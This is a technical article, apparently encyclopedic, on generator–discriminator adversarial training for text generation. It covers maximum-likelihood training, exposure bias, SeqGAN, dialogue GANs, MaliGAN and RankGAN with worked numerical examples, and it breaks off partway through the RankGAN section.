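# Adversarial generator–discriminator training for text and its decline

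## Maximum likelihood and adversarial training before 2016

Adversarial text generation trains two neural networks together. The generator produces text, and the discriminator scores how likely a text is to be human writing rather than the generator's output. The generator is trained to produce text that the discriminator scores as human. Such a pair is a generative adversarial network (GAN), and a GAN that produces text is a language GAN.

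*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced adversarial generator–discriminator training and tested it on images, where it went on to do very well. Researchers began applying it to text in earnest in 2016. Early results looked good until more careful tests compared language GANs with models trained only by maximum likelihood. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) reported that extensive evaluation had found no improvement from existing language GANs.

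By the end of 2015, researchers had published both the case for trying adversarial training on text and the main technical reason it would be hard. Later experiments settled why the method, which succeeded with images, lost to ordinary training for text.

### Training and sampling a language model

Ordinary training here means maximum likelihood, applied to an autoregressive language model. Such a model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from left to right. At each position it takes the tokens so far (the prefix) and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

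q(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · … · q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If a model gives "the" a probability of 0.1 as a first word, "dog" 0.02 after "the", and "barked" 0.05 after "the dog", then the probability of "the dog barked" is their product, one in ten thousand. Any distribution over sequences can be factored this way without approximation.

In 2015 the network was usually a recurrent one, which keeps a summary of the prefix and updates it after each token. It computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

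Maximum-likelihood training (MLE) adjusts the network to make the training text as probable as possible. At each position in the text, it raises the log-probability of the token that actually came next. Training is stable because every position has a known right answer and the objective changes smoothly with the network's parameters. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) surveyed the field in *Neural Text Generation* when adversarial work was at its busiest, and they still credited MLE with better convergence and robustness than its rivals. Most of the best applied systems used MLE.

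To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the prefix, and repeats until it draws an end marker. It can also divide the model's scores by a number, called the softmax temperature, before the softmax step. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A low temperature gives more predictable and less varied text, while a high one makes the choice of tokens closer to random. Changing the temperature doesn't require retraining the model, which matters for comparing generators fairly.

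### Exposure bias and the scheduled-sampling remedy

The model always continues real text during training but has to continue its own output during generation. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) argued in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that this mismatch causes errors to accumulate, because one odd word puts the network in a state that never arose in training and the next word is then likely to be worse. Later authors call the problem exposure bias, and Lu and colleagues add that it grows with the length of the text.

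The remedy was to train the model on inputs that included its own mistakes. For each token in training, the algorithm feeds the network the true previous token with probability ε, and otherwise a token the model has just produced. The target is the real next token either way. Training starts with ε at or near 1, since an untrained model produces noise, and a schedule then lowers ε step by step.

This improved image captioning. With 75,000 training images, the score on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions in runs of up to four words, rose from 28.8 to 30.6, and the method was used in the system that won the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. Other results make the gain look less clear-cut. When Bengio and colleagues fed in uniformly random tokens in place of the model's own, the score was still 29.2, so roughly a fifth of the improvement came from noise of any kind. On METEOR,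 another overlap measure, the gain was a tenth of a point. A model fed its own output throughout training scored 11.2 on BLEU-4.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, then showed that the objective behind scheduled sampling is wrong in principle. Suppose half the texts in a toy language are "thank you" and half are "good morning", and training always gives the model its own previous word instead of the real one. If the real text is "thank you" and the model produces "good" as its first word, the target for the second word is still "you". The model's first word carries no information about the target, so the best prediction after either first word is an even split between "you" and "morning". A model that learns this perfectly will produce "good you" a quarter of the time.

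With the coin set between the extremes, the optimum lies somewhere between the true language and this scrambled one. The method is therefore statistically inconsistent, meaning that even unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model would not recover the true language. At the extreme, the ideal network counts its position in the sentence and ignores the words before it. The score of 11.2 fits Huszár's analysis, though Bengio and colleagues attributed it to the difficulty of learning the task in that regime. Huszár speculated that the captions improved anyway because training had stopped well short of convergence.

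That left the mismatch between training and generation without a sound remedy. In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) began their case for adversarial text training with this unsolved problem. In adversarial training, a discriminator scores complete texts that the generator has written from its own prefixes, so training and generation no longer differ.

### The adversarial game

In the original image version, the generator G takes random noise z and turns it into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. Both networks' training refers to one quantity:

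V(D, G) = E(log D(x)) + E(log(1 − D(G(z))))

The first average is over real images and the second is over noise. Training adjusts D to increase V and G to decrease it, so the objective is called minimax.

What would a perfect discriminator do? Hold the generator fixed and look at a single x. If x turns up with probability p(x) in the data and q(x) in the generator's output, its contribution to V is p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)). A little calculus puts the maximum of this at

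D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The ideal discriminator D* outputs one half where real and generated samples are equally common, near 1 where the generator produces too few samples, and near 0 where it produces too many. D* also gives the ratio p(x)/q(x) without requiring a formula for p.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(p‖q) measures the gap between two distributions. It is the average, over samples from p, of log(p(x)/q(x)), and it is zero only when p and q are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is a symmetric measure defined as the average of the KL divergences from p and from q to their equal mixture. Goodfellow and colleagues substituted D* into V and got −log 4 + 2 · JS(p, q). The generator's task against a perfect discriminator is therefore to minimise the JS divergence. The only solution is q = p, where D outputs one half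 everywhere.

The convergence proof applies to an idealised game in which the discriminator reaches its optimum at every round and q is changed directly, whereas real training changes the parameters of a neural network. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation methods, still describes the practical algorithms as inexact, with no guarantee of global convergence. In practice, programmers alternate small updates of the two networks. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's samples with high confidence, so log(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat and the generator gets almost no gradient. Programmers therefore train the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which gives a stronger gradient.

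Adversarial training still worked on images, though the 2014 results were modest. On a rough estimate of likelihood, the adversarial network beat the best rival on handwritten digits (225 against 214) and lost on faces (2057 against 2110), and its inventors claimed only that the samples were competitive. Larger images followed within two years. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2017) singled out DCGAN, a convolutional design that produced high-quality pictures of bedrooms in one pass. He also remarked that the word "adversarial" is partly a matter of taste, since the discriminator estimates the ratio of p to q and passes this information to the generator, which looks more like teaching than fighting. This view had not changed the mathematics at the time.

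### Likelihood and realism reward different errors

Huszár criticized both scheduled sampling and maximum likelihood. He thought that maximum likelihood was the wrong objective for producing realistic samples, and that exposure bias was a symptom of this.

Maximising likelihood is the same as minimising the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖q). This averages over real text, so it heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to something people actually write. Giving probability to junk increases the divergence only by taking that probability away from real sentences. Reverse KL, KL(q‖p), averages over the model's own output, so it heavily penalises text that people would hardly ever write, but the penalty for leaving out part of the language is comparatively small.

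Huszár argued that, of the two, reverse KL better matches what people want from a generator, because people judge a generator by looking at its samples. He assumed that a sample looks worse the more it surprises the reader, and that readers have a good sense of what real text is like. A model scored only on average surprise could do best by repeating the single most likely sentence, so he added a term that rewards variety, and the sum of the two terms is reverse KL.

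Suppose a language has two good sentences, A and B, and one junk sentence, with real frequencies of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. Model 1 produces them with probabilities 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and Model 2 with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

| Divergence from the data, in nats (lower is better) | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.31 | 1.59 |
| Reverse KL | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.10 | 0.19 |

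By forward KL, model 1 wins easily. Model 2 has all but lost sentence B, and that one term, 0.495 × ln(0.495/0.01), adds 1.93 nats before the other terms bring the total down. By reverse KL, model 2 wins, because model 1 produces junk thirty times too often and pays 0.30 × ln 30, or 1.02 nats, for it. A reader who sees one sentence at a time would side with reverse KL and then some, since model 2 produces junk exactly as rarely as people do. The reader would have to see a whole page of output to notice that it is nearly all sentence A. (Researchers did not measure this kind of loss systematically in language GANs until 2018.)

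Reverse KL cannot be computed in practice because it requires the true probability p(x) of sentences the model has generated, and a training set provides no estimate of that probability for a sentence it doesn't contain. Huszár saw adversarial training as a way around this problem. He argued that the JS divergence lies between the two KLs, behaves more like reverse KL when the model is too simple for the data, and can be approximated using a discriminator. In his account, this explains why adversarial training produces attractive samples.

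The last row of the table shows that JS agrees with forward KL in this example, so an ordinary GAN does not automatically favour realism over coverage, even in theory. Huszár proposed a more general version of JS with an adjustable weight on the real data, which one changes by altering the mix of real and generated samples in the discriminator's training. A weight near 0 gives the same ranking as forward KL, a weight near 1 gives the same ranking as reverse KL, and a weight of one half is the standard GAN. In this example, model 1 is still narrowly ahead at a weight of 0.9 (0.053 against 0.058), and model 2 overtakes it only somewhere between 0.9 and 0.99.

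Evidence from image generation also counts against this account of why GAN samples look good. Goodfellow once held a similar view but gave it up for two reasons. Researchers had by then trained GANs to approximate forward KL, and the images were just as sharp and just as lacking in variety. Also, minimizing reverse KL should produce as many kinds of output as the model has capacity for, but GANs often produce fewer. He concluded that this lack of variety, known as mode collapse, comes from a defect in the training procedure rather than the choice of divergence. He did not claim to know why the images were sharp.

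Huszár's point about likelihood still holds, because it does not depend on what GANs do. Both KL divergences are zero only when q = p, and they differ only in which errors they penalize most. This difference was important for the recurrent networks of 2015, which made many errors, but it matters much less for a model that fits real text closely.

### A word cannot change slightly

None of this would help unless the discriminator's judgement could reach the generator, and for text the usual route is closed.

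An image generator learns from the discriminator through the chain rule. The gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to each pixel indicates whether making that pixel slightly lighter or darker would raise the score. Multiplying these gradients by the gradients of the pixels with respect to the generator's parameters gives a direction in which to change the generator. This works because a pixel's brightness can change from 0.50 to 0.51 and the result is still an image.

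Now suppose the output is the word "river". The gradient may well give a direction, but no word lies a hundredth of the way from "river" to "stream". Storing words as numbers does not help, because if "river" is entry 4,120 in the vocabulary, entry 4,120.01 does not exist, and entry 4,121 may be an unrelated word such as "rivet". Yu and colleagues made the same point, noting that a limited dictionary probably has no token that matches the "slight change" a discriminator indicates.

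Picking a token is a step function of the model's probabilities. If the random draw is fixed and a small parameter change raises the probability of "river" from 0.41 to 0.42, the pick almost certainly stays the same. If it does change, it jumps to another word. The derivative of the output is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the chain rule multiplies the discriminator's gradient by zero. Maximum likelihood avoids this problem because it takes the next token from the training text and differentiates only that token's probability, which varies smoothly with the parameters.

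Goodfellow and colleagues, who invented GANs, wrote in the conference version of their 2014 paper that GANs "cannot model discrete data". Huszár recommended adversarial training as the best choice for generative modelling, but acknowledged at the end of his paper that it was unclear how to apply it to discrete models. Goodfellow's tutorial listed three possible ways around the problem. The generator could produce continuous vectors that a program then decodes into words. A smooth approximation, such as the Gumbel-softmax, could replace the sampling step. Or the generator could be trained with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from reinforcement learning that needs only a score for each finished sample and no gradient from the discriminator. Yu and colleagues chose REINFORCE.

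## SeqGAN: a discriminator's verdict used as a reward, 2016–2017

In SeqGAN, Yu and colleagues used the discriminator's output as the reward in REINFORCE. They treated the generator, an LSTM (a recurrent network that can hold information over longer stretches of text), as an agent in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and learns from the rewards. The state is the prefix produced so far, and the action is the choice of the next token. The policy, or rule for picking an action, is the generator's probability distribution over the vocabulary. Adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix, so all the randomness is in the policy.

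The reward comes once, at the end. It is D(Y), the discriminator's output for the finished sentence Y. The earlier steps earn nothing.

### From a score to a gradient

Let q(Y) be the probability that the generator produces the sentence Y. The generator's expected reward is

J = Σ q(Y) · D(Y)

where the sum covers every possible sentence. The discriminator stays fixed while the generator updates, so D(Y) is simply a number attached to each sentence. The generator's parameters affect J only through q(Y), which changes smoothly with them, and so

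∇J = Σ ∇q(Y) · D(Y)

With a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and sentences of 20 tokens, this sum has about 10⁷⁴ terms. REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, makes it manageable with an identity from calculus, ∇q = q · ∇log q:

∇J = Σ q(Y) · D(Y) · ∇log q(Y)

This is now an average over sentences drawn from the generator, and a program can estimate an average by sampling. It draws one sentence, gets its score, and uses

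D(Y) · [∇log q(y₁) + ∇log q(y₂ | y₁) + … + ∇log q(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

as its estimate of the gradient. REINFORCE differentiates only the probabilities of the chosen tokens, so it doesn't matter that the tokens themselves can't change slightly.

Maximum-likelihood training (MLE) uses the same expression in square brackets. Lu and colleagues describe MLE as the case where the text is real and the reward is always 1. In SeqGAN, the generator produces the text, and the reward scales each update.

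SeqGAN's generator gets much less information from the discriminator than an image generator does. It receives a single number, and the only way to discover what would have scored better is to sample other text.

The gradient estimate is also noisy. D(Y) is a probability and so never negative, which means each update makes the sampled tokens more likely even when the sample is bad. Suppose "flows" and "sings" each have probability 0.5 after some prefix and would receive rewards of 0.6 and 0.2. Over many draws, "flows" gains probability because its updates are larger, and "sings" loses probability because the two must sum to one. But any single draw of "sings" makes "sings" more likely. The usual fix, which SeqGAN's published update does not include, is to subtract a baseline close to the average reward, here 0.4. Drawing "sings" then gives a reward of −0.2 and makes it less likely, while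 the average gradient stays the same.

### Rollouts and their cost

If every token receives the score of the whole sentence, one bad word can lower the score of nineteen good ones. Yu and colleagues wanted a separate value for each token, but their discriminator could judge only finished sentences. They also pointed out that a prefix's value should reflect the sentences it leads to rather than just its quality so far, much as a chess or Go player may accept a loss now for a win later.

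Their solution was to finish the sentence several times over. To value a token, the program keeps the prefix up to and including that token, samples the remaining tokens from the generator, and repeats this N times. Each completion is a rollout. The value of the token is the average score of the completions:

Q(y₁, …, yₜ) = (1/N) · [D(Y¹) + D(Y²) + … + D(Yᴺ)]

The last token needs no rollout because the sentence is already finished, so its value is D(Y). The token values replace D(Y) in the gradient, so each token's term has its own weight.

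Suppose the generator has produced "the old river". To estimate the value of "river", the program samples three endings and the discriminator scores each one. A gibberish ending gets 0.2, a decent sentence gets 0.6, and a dull but grammatical one gets 0.4. The value of "river" after "the old" is their average, (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.4. With scores this scattered, the standard error of a three-rollout average is about 0.12, and sixteen rollouts would reduce it to about 0.05. The value depends on the generator as well as the prefix, so a promising opening gets a low value if the current generator usually completes it badly.

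Yu and colleagues do not state how many rollouts they used. ChenChengKuan (2018), in *SeqGAN_tensorflow*, an unofficial reimplementation of their main experiment, used 16 per prefix. A 20-token sentence has 19 unfinished prefixes, so the discriminator must score 19 × 16 = 304 rollouts plus the finished sentence, for a total of 305 scores. The generator must also sample 3,040 extra tokens to complete the prefixes, whereas maximum-likelihood training reads the 20 tokens once and samples nothing. A 200-token text needs 3,185 scores and 318,400 extra tokens, because the number of extra tokens grows roughly with the square of the length.

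### The training procedure

The discriminator in SeqGAN was a convolutional network, which slides windows of various widths along the sentence and responds to patterns of tokens inside them. For sequences of 20 tokens the windows ran from a single token to the whole sequence. The full algorithm goes as follows:

1. Train the generator by maximum likelihood on real sentences until it converges.
2. Sample sentences from the generator, and train the discriminator to tell them from the real ones.
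3. Sample a sentence from the generator, value each token with rollouts, and update the generator with the policy gradient. Repeat this for a chosen number of generator steps.
4. Sample a fresh set of generated sentences, as many as there are real ones, and train the discriminator on both sets for a chosen number of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data). Repeat this for a chosen number of discriminator steps.
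5. Return to step 3, and stop when the generator no longer improves.

SeqGAN could refine a language model already trained with MLE, but it couldn't do much without that pretraining. When Yu and colleagues cut the pretraining to 20 epochs, far short of convergence, the adversarial phase improved the generator slowly and erratically. A nearly random generator produces sentences that the discriminator rejects with high confidence, so almost every token gets the same low reward and the gradient has no useful direction.

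The balance between steps 3 and 4 then decided whether training was stable. Yu and colleagues compared four settings:

| Generator steps per round | Fresh sets of generated sentences | Epochs on each set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | Fast gains at first, then a misleading signal |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | Less unstable |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | Stable |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | Stable, with better overall performance |

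When the generator took a hundred steps per round, its sentences drifted away from those the discriminator had trained on, and the discriminator's scores became unreliable. Updating the discriminator after every generator step fixed this. Pairing the same real sentences with several different sets of generated ones helped further, because it gave the discriminator more varied fakes to learn from. Yu and colleagues linked this to the optimal discriminator that the GAN convergence proof assumes.

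The best setting favors the discriminator more heavily than the table suggests. In ChenChengKuan's code, which uses this setting, each round has one generator update on a batch of 64 sentences and about 4,700 discriminator updates. However, the notes to *SeqGAN PyTorch*, another unofficial reimplementation, warn that a discriminator that is too powerful gives no useful feedback, while one that is too weak guesses at random.

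### The oracle test

It's hard to grade a text generator because nobody knows the true probability of a sentence. Yu and colleagues got around this with an artificial language. They gave an LSTM random weights and called it the oracle. The oracle produced 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens, which served as the training data. Because the oracle assigns a probability to any sequence, it could also grade the results. Each trained generator produced 100,000 sequences, and the researchers computed the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) that the oracle gave them:

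NLL = −E(log p(Y))

Here p is the oracle's distribution, and the average is over the generator's sequences. The oracle stands in for Huszár's human reader, and the NLL measures that reader's average surprise. A low NLL means the oracle could plausibly have produced such sequences.

| Generator | Oracle NLL in nats (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 10.310 |
| MLE | 9.038 |
| Scheduled sampling | 8.985 |
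| Policy gradient with BLEU as the reward | 8.946 |
| SeqGAN | 8.736 |

The published formula sums the surprise over the whole sequence, but these figures must be averages per token. ChenChengKuan's code divides by the length, and it uses a vocabulary of 5,000. With that vocabulary, a total of 10.3 for twenty tokens drawn uniformly at random is impossible, because each has an expected surprise of at least ln 5,000, or 8.5 nats, whatever the oracle's weights are.

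SeqGAN's lead of 0.302 nats per token over MLE adds up to about 6 nats over 20 tokens, making a typical SeqGAN sequence roughly 400 times as probable under the oracle as a typical MLE sequence. But MLE had already achieved 1.27 of the 1.57 nats per token by which SeqGAN improved on random output.

The BLEU row is a control. That system used the same policy gradient with rollouts, but its reward was overlap with the training data instead of a discriminator's score. It gained 0.09 over MLE, less than a third of SeqGAN's gain, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the result. Yu and colleagues concluded that a learned discriminator is a more general and effective guide than a fixed measure such as BLEU.

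The SeqGAN paper reported p-values below one in a million for its model against each rival. However, the tests compared the scores of generated sequences, and with 100,000 sequences even a small difference would be statistically significant. The p-values don't indicate how much the results would vary if someone trained the models again.

ChenChengKuan did train them again, with an oracle and discriminator based on the original code. During maximum-likelihood pretraining, the NLL stalled near 9.10 after about 35 epochs and stayed there for the remaining 80 or so. Adversarial training then lowered it to 8.72 within 40 rounds and to 8.67 by the end. The drop is about as large as the original one and began with the adversarial phase, so insufficient pretraining is unlikely to explain it. But according to *SeqGAN PyTorch*, the adversarial phase sometimes lowered the NLL only slightly, and sometimes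 raised it.

### Poems, speeches and tunes

Yu and colleagues' first experiment on real text used classical Chinese quatrains, which have four lines and twenty characters in all. They trained the models on 16,394 quatrains without giving them any rules of rhyme or tone. They then mixed 20 real poems with 20 from SeqGAN and 20 from an MLE model, and asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry whether a person or a machine had written each one. A poem scored 1 for each expert who thought a person had written it.

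The average score was 0.417 for MLE, 0.536 for SeqGAN and 0.601 for the real poems. SeqGAN closed almost two thirds of the gap between MLE and the human poets, and Yu and colleagues gave a p-value of 0.0034 for its lead over MLE. They also described SeqGAN as comparable to real human data, but published no significance test for that comparison. The task was hard, since the experts labelled real poems as machine-written in about four in ten judgements. Twenty poems are also a small sample of a generator's output, however many experts read them.

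BLEU-2, an automatic score that counts overlap in single characters and pairs, ranked the poems in the same order as the experts did. It was 0.667 for MLE, 0.739 for SeqGAN and 0.746 for real poems. The reference was the entire test set, so any pair of characters in a generated poem counted as a match if it occurred in any test poem.

The second corpus was 11,092 paragraphs from Barack Obama's political speeches. SeqGAN raised BLEU-3 from 0.519 to 0.556 and BLEU-4 from 0.416 to 0.427. The gain was smaller on BLEU-4, which takes in longer runs of words. The paper reports no human ratings of the generated speeches and no scores for real paragraphs to compare with these. On 695 folk tunes, encoded as sequences of 32 notes, BLEU-4 rose from 0.921 to 0.941, and a separate measure of pitch error fell from 22.4 to 20.6.

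Yu and colleagues took these results as evidence that adversarial training could overcome the limits of maximum likelihood estimation (MLE). The case looked strong in 2016 because the generator had the same architecture as the MLE baseline, started from the MLE solution, and improved on it in tests on an artificial language, two kinds of text and music. Adversarial training also seemed to address exposure bias. However, the experiments measured only quality, a limitation that critics took up in 2018.

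Other researchers quickly built on SeqGAN's training method. ChenChengKuan lists five papers from 2017 and 2018 that did so, three of them on describing images. Lu and colleagues, from the same research group as SeqGAN's inventors, still called its results promising in 2018. They also noted its similarity to generative adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent copies expert behaviour and a discriminator supplies the reward. Both belong to a wider family of methods that learn what to reward from examples because nobody can write the reward down.

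### Dialogue as a Turing test

Such a reward seemed well suited to dialogue, because it was hard to write a formula for a good reply and models trained by maximum likelihood tended to give dull, generic or repetitive ones. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) borrowed the idea of the Turing test. Their generator produced a reply to the two preceding utterances, and their discriminator used the conversation and the reply to estimate the probability that a person had written the reply. They pretrained the generator on film and television subtitles.

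Their version of REINFORCE subtracted a baseline, which another network predicted from the conversation so far. They also gave each token its own reward, because a single score for the whole reply would penalize every word alike. In their example, the question is "what's your name", a person answers "I am John", and the model answers "I don't know". Both replies begin with "I", so the penalty should fall only on "don't" and "know".

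Li and colleagues tried two ways to reward single tokens. The first was SeqGAN's rollouts, with five completions per prefix. A 20-token reply needed 100 completions, and a batch of 128 examples took about a minute on one graphics processor, so they used eight. The second was to train the discriminator on unfinished replies as well, which removed the need for rollouts. Because a reply's opening words recur in all of its prefixes, the discriminator overfitted to them, so the researchers drew only one random prefix from each reply. The second method was much faster but made the discriminator less accurate, and rollouts gave better results when there was time to run them.

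Training on the adversarial reward alone failed. Even with a pretrained generator, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose sharply within a few hours. According to Li and colleagues, the generator at some point gets worse by accident, and the discriminator starts to catch nearly all its replies. The low rewards indicate that these replies are bad but not what a good reply looks like, and random sampling is very unlikely to produce one.

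To remedy this, they also updated the generator on human replies, with a reward of 1. They recognised that this is the same as maximum-likelihood training. The system that worked therefore alternated between the two objectives, so its results support adding adversarial training to maximum-likelihood training rather than replacing it.

In the main comparison, three crowd workers judged each pair of replies for 200 test items. The baseline system generates many candidate replies with an MLE model and reranks them by mutual information, which favours replies specific to the message. The judges preferred the adversarial system's reply in 62% of cases and the baseline's in 18%, and the rest were ties. For simulated three-turn conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%. Given a question about how long someone had suffered from "this falling sickness", the plain MLE model replied that it was not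 a doctor, while the adversarial one replied "A few months, I guess."

This is the best evidence from the early period that readers liked the output of adversarial training, but it doesn't compare the system with plain MLE, which appears only in the automatic tests. For those tests, Li and colleagues trained a separate evaluator to tell machine replies from human ones and counted how often it was wrong. A perfect generator would score 0.5. The MLE model scored 0.049 when it always took the most probable next token, and the adversarial system scored 0.098, so the evaluator was still right about nine times in ten. The evaluator was also unreliable. On four tasks where the right score was known in advance, it was off by 0.193 on average, about four times the gap between the two systems.

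The MLE model scored by far the highest, 0.372, when it sampled its tokens at random, although some of its replies were incoherent or ungrammatical. To check for such cases, Li and colleagues also measured how often an evaluator could tell a model's replies from randomly chosen human replies. The evaluator succeeded 95% of the time with the adversarial system but only 68% of the time with the sampled replies, which suggests that much of the sampled replies' high score came from randomness. A learned evaluator could thus give text a high score for the wrong reason, even when the generator had not been trained to exploit it.

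In preliminary experiments, the same training brought no clear gain in machine translation. Li and colleagues guessed that the adversarial reward helps most in tasks such as conversation, where many different outputs are acceptable, and least where the source sentence largely determines the output.

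## Attempts to repair the learning signal, 2016–2019

SeqGAN's generator learned from the discriminator's scores, which were always noisy and became nearly useless once the discriminator was too accurate. Its successors still trained the two networks against each other but changed what the generator received from the discriminator. *Adversarial Text Generation via Feature-Mover's Distance* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2018) divided these methods into two groups. One group kept the policy gradient and tried to make the reward more useful. The other replaced each token with a continuous substitute so that ordinary gradients could pass from the discriminator to the generator.

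### Noisy gradients or biased ones

A policy gradient estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many samples approaches the true gradient of the expected reward. An estimate from a single sample can still be far off. In the earlier example, "flows" and "sings" each have probability 0.5 and earn rewards of 0.6 and 0.2. A score a sets the generator's preference, so that the probability of "flows" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The true gradient of the expected reward with respect to a is 0.1. Drawing "flows" gives an estimate of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and drawing "sings" gives 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1. The two estimates average 0.1, but the second has the wrong sign, and their standard deviation of 0.2 is twice the true gradient.

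A baseline of 0.4 removes all the noise here, because both draws then give 0.1. No single baseline can do that when there are thousands of possible tokens at each of 20 positions.

In the continuous approach, the generator outputs a blend that is half the vector for "flows" and half the vector for "sings". The discriminator's score changes smoothly with the blend, so the chain rule applies and the gradient is much less noisy. But this gradient is for a different problem, because real text never contains a blended word. The discriminator's score for the blend need not lie between its scores for the two words, and the slope at the halfway point could favour "sings" even though "flows" gets three times the reward. This error is a bias, so drawing more samples doesn't reduce it.

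Neither reinforcement learning nor the continuous approach was obviously better. In *Adversarial Feature Matching for Text Generation* (2017), Zhang, Gan and colleagues chose the continuous approach because they found that REINFORCE had very large variance in their experiments. But they also called reinforcement learning a promising way to improve their generator, which struggled with long sentences.

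### When the discriminator is nearly always right

Suppose a strong discriminator gives four generated sentences scores of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.006. These scores contain useful information, since the last is six times the first. But SeqGAN multiplies each update by the score. The average multiplier is 0.003, compared with 0.5 for a discriminator that can't distinguish real from generated text, so the generator's updates are about 170 times smaller. Subtracting the average as a baseline gives −0.002, −0.001, 0 and 0.003, which have sensible signs but still produce tiny updates.

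The discriminator usually had the advantage, because telling clumsy sentences from real ones is easier than writing good ones. In *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*, Che, Li and colleagues (2017) found that even after careful pretraining, the generator had trouble getting positive and stable rewards. They argued that a well-chosen baseline could not solve the problem.

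### MaliGAN: the density ratio as a reward

Che and colleagues' own method, MaliGAN, starts from the maximum-likelihood gradient. In the notation used so far, p(Y) is the probability of a sentence in real text and q(Y) is its probability under the generator. Maximum likelihood follows the average of ∇log q(Y) over real text:

Σ p(Y) · ∇log q(Y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(Y) changes nothing:

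Σ q(Y) · [p(Y)/q(Y)] · ∇log q(Y)

The maximum-likelihood gradient is now an average over the generator's own sentences, and it has exactly the form of REINFORCE with the density ratio p(Y)/q(Y) as the reward. A generator that samples its own text and receives this reward therefore follows the maximum-likelihood gradient on average, provided q gives some probability to every sentence that occurs in real text.

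Nobody can compute p, but the ideal discriminator outputs D* = p/(p + q), and so

D*/(1 − D*) = p/q

If the generator produces a sentence a quarter as often as people do, the ideal discriminator scores it 0.8. MaliGAN weights that sentence by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which exactly offsets how rarely the generator produces it compared with people.

The new reward also gave the generator a steadier target. Che and colleagues showed that training on log D, with a bonus for variety, amounts to minimising a reverse KL divergence from a distribution that changes whenever the discriminator does. MaliGAN minimises the forward KL from an estimate of the real distribution, and this estimate stays roughly constant while the discriminator is near its optimum.

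With the raw ratio, a score of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and a score of 0.999 gives 999, so one sentence can dominate a whole batch. MaliGAN therefore normalises the weights within each batch and subtracts a baseline that rises slowly from 0 to 1. Once the baseline reaches 1, dividing each weight by the batch average before subtracting gives the four sentences above weights of −0.67, −0.33, 0 and 1.00. (The printed formula divides by the batch total, which would leave no weight above zero with a baseline of 1. Dividing by the average gives the zero sum that Che and colleagues describe.) This keeps the updates a normal size even when the discriminator scores every sentence very low, and some sentence in the batch always counts as relatively good. However, the rescaling magnifies a difference between 0.001 and 0.006 whether or not it is meaningful, and if it is noise, the generator will learn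 from noise.

A fuller version of MaliGAN added rollouts and training on partly real sentences. The program gives the generator the opening of a real sentence and has it write several endings. It compares these endings only with each other, so every real sentence contributes some signal and a few very successful endings can't dominate the signal. At first the generator writes only the last few words, and the real opening gets shorter as training goes on.

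Both versions of MaliGAN started from a generator pretrained by MLE. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, test perplexity (lower is better) was 138.2 with MLE alone, 125.3 with basic MaliGAN and 123.8 with the full version. On Chinese poems with seven characters to a line, perplexity fell from 192.7 to 180.2, and BLEU-2 rose from 0.319 to 0.553.

MaliGAN's advantage in perplexity is surprising, because MLE optimises that measure directly. With a perfect discriminator, MaliGAN would have the same expected gradient as MLE, which computes it from real sentences without sampling or a second network. Any gain must therefore come from another source, and Che and colleagues suggested two. The generator trains on its own output, and it overfits less because a discriminator might detect when generated text reproduces noise from the training set. Reduced overfitting is a plausible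 explanation for a small corpus, but other ways of preventing it need much less computation. A year later, Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai (2018) ran an extensive search on the same corpus for *MaskGAN* and found that adversarial training did not improve on the perplexity of the best maximum-likelihood models.

### RankGAN: scores relative to other sentences

In *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2017) argued that a verdict of "real" or "generated" was too crude for something as varied as language. Their system, RankGAN, replaces the discriminator with a ranker, which takes a generated sentence together with some human-written ones and ranks them by how close they are to a human-written reference sentence.

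The ranker turns each sentence into a vector, measures its cosine similarity to the reference's vector, and applies a softmax across the group. For example, suppose a generated sentence has a similarity of 0.5 to the reference, a human one has 0.7, and similarities are multiplied by 5 before the softmax. The generated sentence then gets a rank score of e²·⁵/(e²·⁵ + e³·⁵), or 0.27. The reward is the average score over several references. The ranker learns to lower the rank of generated sentences, while the generator learns to raise it. SeqGAN's rollouts supply a value for each unfinished sentence.

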